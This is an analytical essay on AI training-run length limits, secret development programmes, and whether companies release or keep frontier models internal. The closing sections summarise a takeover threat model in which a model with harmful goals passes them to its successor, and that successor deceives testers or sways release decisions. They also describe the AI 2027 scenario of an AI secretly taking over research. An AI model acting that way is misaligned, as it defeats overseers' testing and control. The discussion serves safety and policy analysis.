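| Length of run | Fourfold growth a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 6 months | 94 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 12 months | 94 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
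| 24 months | 47 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 36 months | 18 per cent | 48 per cent |

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that chip performance per dollar grew 1.35 times a year and that better methods made each operation three times as effective each year. Together these rates give growth of about four times a year and a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The rate of 2.5 is Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. It doesn't count improvements in methods. In 2023 the rate was about six, which would have given a limit of less than seven months. When chip supply grows more slowly, developers gain less by waiting, so longer runs make more sense.

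### What happens when the assumptions change

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation for several cases. The last column below uses their formulas with newer growth rates: 1.49 times a year for chip performance per dollar, 3 times for methods and 2.5 times for spending. The spending rate is Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 for training costs, divided by 1.4 to remove the growth that comes from longer runs.

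| What improves while the developer waits | Limit with 2022 rates | Limit with newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years | 8 months |
| Chips and budget, with nothing added mid-run | 9.1 months | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with nothing added mid-run | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added mid-run | 10.2 months | 6.5 months |

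If a developer has a fixed budget, it can't get more money by waiting, so the calculation no longer includes budget growth. The same is true if it can add chips during the run, because it can still spend later money on chips for the same model. If methods also stay the same, the calculation includes only the improvement in chips, and the limit rises to years.

A developer that has to settle on a method at the start still has a reason to wait for better ones. One reader of *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with an improved method. If they could add both new chips and new methods without losing any work, the newer rates would give a limit of about 14 months. But changing the size or design of the neural network often means starting again.

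The rate of improvement in methods is the least certain input. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best methods improve about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. Combined with the newer rate for chips, this estimate would put the limit between three and eight months, with a central figure under five.

Other complications mostly shorten the limit. Chips break down, and Meta's team could not train OPT-175B for more than a day or two at a time without a failure. Uncertainty about future chips and methods also makes it risky to commit to a long run. A company that rents its chips could in theory wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number for a short time, but this works only for small runs because developers have to reserve the largest clusters a year or more ahead.

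### How long real runs last

The original transformer took 12 hours to train on eight chips in 2017. Seven years later, Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on 16,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the length of the run about 120-fold.

| Model | Year of release | Length of training run |
|---|---|---|
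| GPT-4 | 2023 | 90 to 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 57 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 90 to 165 days |

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* takes the GPT-4 figure from leaked data. The DeepSeek figure is based on the assumption that the company used all 2,048 of its chips throughout the run. These runs are much shorter than a year, and only the top of GPT-4.5's range reaches the shortest limit in the previous table.

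Training runs have been getting longer, however. In a sample of 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. In a separate analysis, it put the factor at 1.53. At the slower rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

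Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard has newer growth rates for compute and cost but none for run length, so it is unclear whether this trend has continued. Extending it from GPT-4.5's run in 2024 would give runs of six to eleven months by mid-2026. OpenAI seems to have used a shorter training run for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks competition left no time for a larger pre-training run lasting several months, partly because Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming.

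NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that Musk pledged to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. Even if he kept the pledge, the training runs could have overlapped, so monthly releases would not mean that each model took a month to train.

The formula may give a reasonable limit without describing how developers decide. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study that Epoch AI researchers supervised in 2023, tested it on 95 runs. The longest run, in 2019, took six months, which exceeded only the shortest limit the study considered, 5.4 months. But developers did not behave as the theory predicts. On average they trained on chips that were two and a half years out of date, and longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, so many developers could have saved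 money by training longer.

Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, gave the study's author a simple explanation: progress in chips and methods is too unpredictable to plan around. An Epoch AI researcher later said that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. If that is right, competition usually ends a training run well before the point the formula gives.

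### Why a secret programme can last longer than a run

These limits make a single very long training run unlikely. With fourfold annual growth, a three-year run would end with less than a fifth of the compute that a competitor could get from an 8.7-month run finishing on the same day. But the limits do not rule out a surprise from a model that took years to build in secret.

A secret programme can consist of many runs, though. A developer could train a model for six months, use it to write code and training text for the next one, and repeat this for ten years without any run exceeding the limit. The formula also covers only the time up to the end of training, not how long the company then waits to release the model. Most research compute goes on work outside final runs, at least at the companies Epoch AI studied. Safe Superintelligence has already worked for 29 months without releasing anything.

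Falling behind is a bigger problem for such a programme. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a secret model 7 points ahead of the best public one would lose its lead in about six months, and the developer would have to train a better model to stay ahead.

Training frontier models repeatedly is expensive. A developer might make one frontier run a year for three years, starting at the $490 million that Grok 4's run cost. If the cost of a run were multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, the three final runs would cost $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion in total. If final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, the whole programme would need roughly $20 billion to $80 billion for computing alone. By comparison, Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised about $7 billion. A state or a very rich company could afford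 more, and a developer whose secret models made its research much cheaper might need less.

### Why companies release models or keep them

The best recent source on how AI researchers see these choices is an interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

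Field and colleagues asked what companies would do with AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. The table shows how many interviews included each reason. Some participants gave reasons for both outcomes.

| Outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | To avoid helping competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | To save scarce chips for research | 10 |
| Keep internal | To prevent misuse and copying | 6 |
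| Release | To earn revenue and satisfy investors | 10 |
| Release | Because governments would intervene | 7 |
| Release | Because of the company's culture or business model | 6 |
| Release | Because outsiders would find valuable uses | 4 |
| Release | Because secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One participant, a start-up founder, thought other researchers overestimated how likely secrecy was. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said, because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Investors will sometimes fund a company with no product, as they have with Safe Superintelligence, but it has raised much less than $20 billion in total.

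Releasing a model also lets a company improve it with feedback from users, as OpenAI did when it used feedback from ChatGPT to finish GPT-4. Release probably helps with recruitment too. Researchers whose work is kept secret have less to show their next employer, so a secretive company may have to offer them more pay or a more attractive goal.

The argument for keeping a model for internal use depends largely on the value of its computing time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026, so by this estimate research would be almost five times as valuable a use of its chips. But the estimate was a guess, and additional research is probably worth less as a company does more of it. Research also does not bring in immediate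 revenue to cover computing bills. Anthropic's decision to divide its computers between customers and its own work makes sense whether or not the estimate is right.

A company can also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the best one private. A doctoral student in the study expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train cheaper models for customers. Customers would get much of the benefit, but competitors could not train their own models on the strongest model's answers.

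Companies keep some models internal for reasons that have little to do with hiding a long-term project. Acharya and Delaney describe a programming assistant that Google trained on its own private data and offers only to its engineers. Selling such a model could expose the data, and a model tailored to Google's code may be of little use to anyone else.

Keeping a model secret prevents rivals from copying it through its answers, but doesn't prevent the theft of its weights. Acharya and Delaney argue that unreleased models are especially attractive to thieves, because anyone who waits for the public version will still be months behind. A company that keeps its best models secret for longer also has to protect them for longer. Acharya and Delaney report that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels defined by RAND. The first level stops amateur hackers,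 and the fifth is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

### What the 25 researchers expected

Twenty of the participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them said it would depend on the company.

These numbers are too small to measure opinion in the field. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the true share expecting internal use could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, and the share expecting release from 8 to 42 per cent. The sample was not random, because ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, and 157 of the researchers invited did not take part. People who think a lot about automated AI research were probably more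 willing to spend an hour discussing it.

The way the study counted answers also has problems. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, and only one researcher developed the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. They report in the abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves, which is higher than the count of ten out of 20, and they do not explain the difference.

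The study is better evidence of the reasons insiders find convincing. Twelve people independently mentioned competitors and ten mentioned a shortage of chips, so these are probably common considerations among researchers close to the work. The study also shows that expecting more secrecy is a respectable view among them, though not that the probability of secrecy is 50 per cent.

Events since the interviews have given each side some support. Field and colleagues' broad definition covers any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell programming agents that their own researchers use heavily, so companies have already released systems that meet this definition. A stricter definition, which they cite but did not use, requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. No company has publicly released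 a system that clearly meets it, so the prediction remains open.

Less evidence so far supports the participants who expected governments to force models into the open. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, reports that the American government used export controls to delay the release of Claude Fable and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

AI Futures also wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario and one of the best-known forecasts of secrecy. In it, an AI system takes over all AI research at the leading company in late 2027 and builds a far more capable successor by December. Only the company and a few senior officials know, because the public versions are months behind. The scenario illustrates how a delay of months could hide large advances if progress became very fast. It does not show that progress will be that fast, and 16 of the interviews included doubts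 that technical constraints would allow explosive growth.

### Whether earlier release would be safer

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety efforts that delay only public release may do harm. Its author worries mainly about a takeover by an AI system or by a small group of people controlling one. A company first uses a model internally to build its successor, then releases the successor. If the first model has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals to the successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be capable enough to deceive the testers or influence the release decision.

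On this view, a long delay before public release does not make the dangerous stage safer, and it keeps outsiders from seeing that stage. Public release lets more people understand what AI can do, gives safety researchers better systems to study, and spreads power more widely. The author thinks that releasing a model only to selected partners provides a small part of these benefits. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

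Acharya and Delaney see the delay as a useful "adaptation buffer", a period in which security companies can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its author worries that the public would later face a sudden large improvement and be less prepared for it.

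The case for the buffer is strongest for problems that defenders can fix in a few months. A software company can repair a flaw once it learns of it, but no comparable repair protects people from a new biological weapon. The buffer also works only if defenders get access to the model during the delay, so a model that stays entirely inside the company gives them no time to prepare.

A more serious objection is that release helps competitors, which reduces the leader's advantage and speeds up AI development overall. The essay's author calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of early release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Companies could limit the effect by blocking the use of their models for advanced AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do.

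Nick Bostrom thinks openness in AI development mostly benefits society in the short term. In the long term, he expects that sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrives. A developer with rivals just behind it may have to forgo safety measures that cause delay or make its system less capable. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals, which does less to help a competitor catch up.

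His argument is stronger against publishing a method than against selling access to a model, since customers see the answers but not the code. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests this difference can be small. A lead improves safety only if the company uses it for that purpose. A developer that kept its best model secret and used it to build the next one as fast as possible would gain a larger lead without becoming any more careful.

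The essay proposes that if a model can almost fully automate AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for its own research. Outsiders could then examine the model before it helped build a successor, but competitors would get it just as early. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is a much weaker step in the same direction, since it delays internal use without requiring a release.
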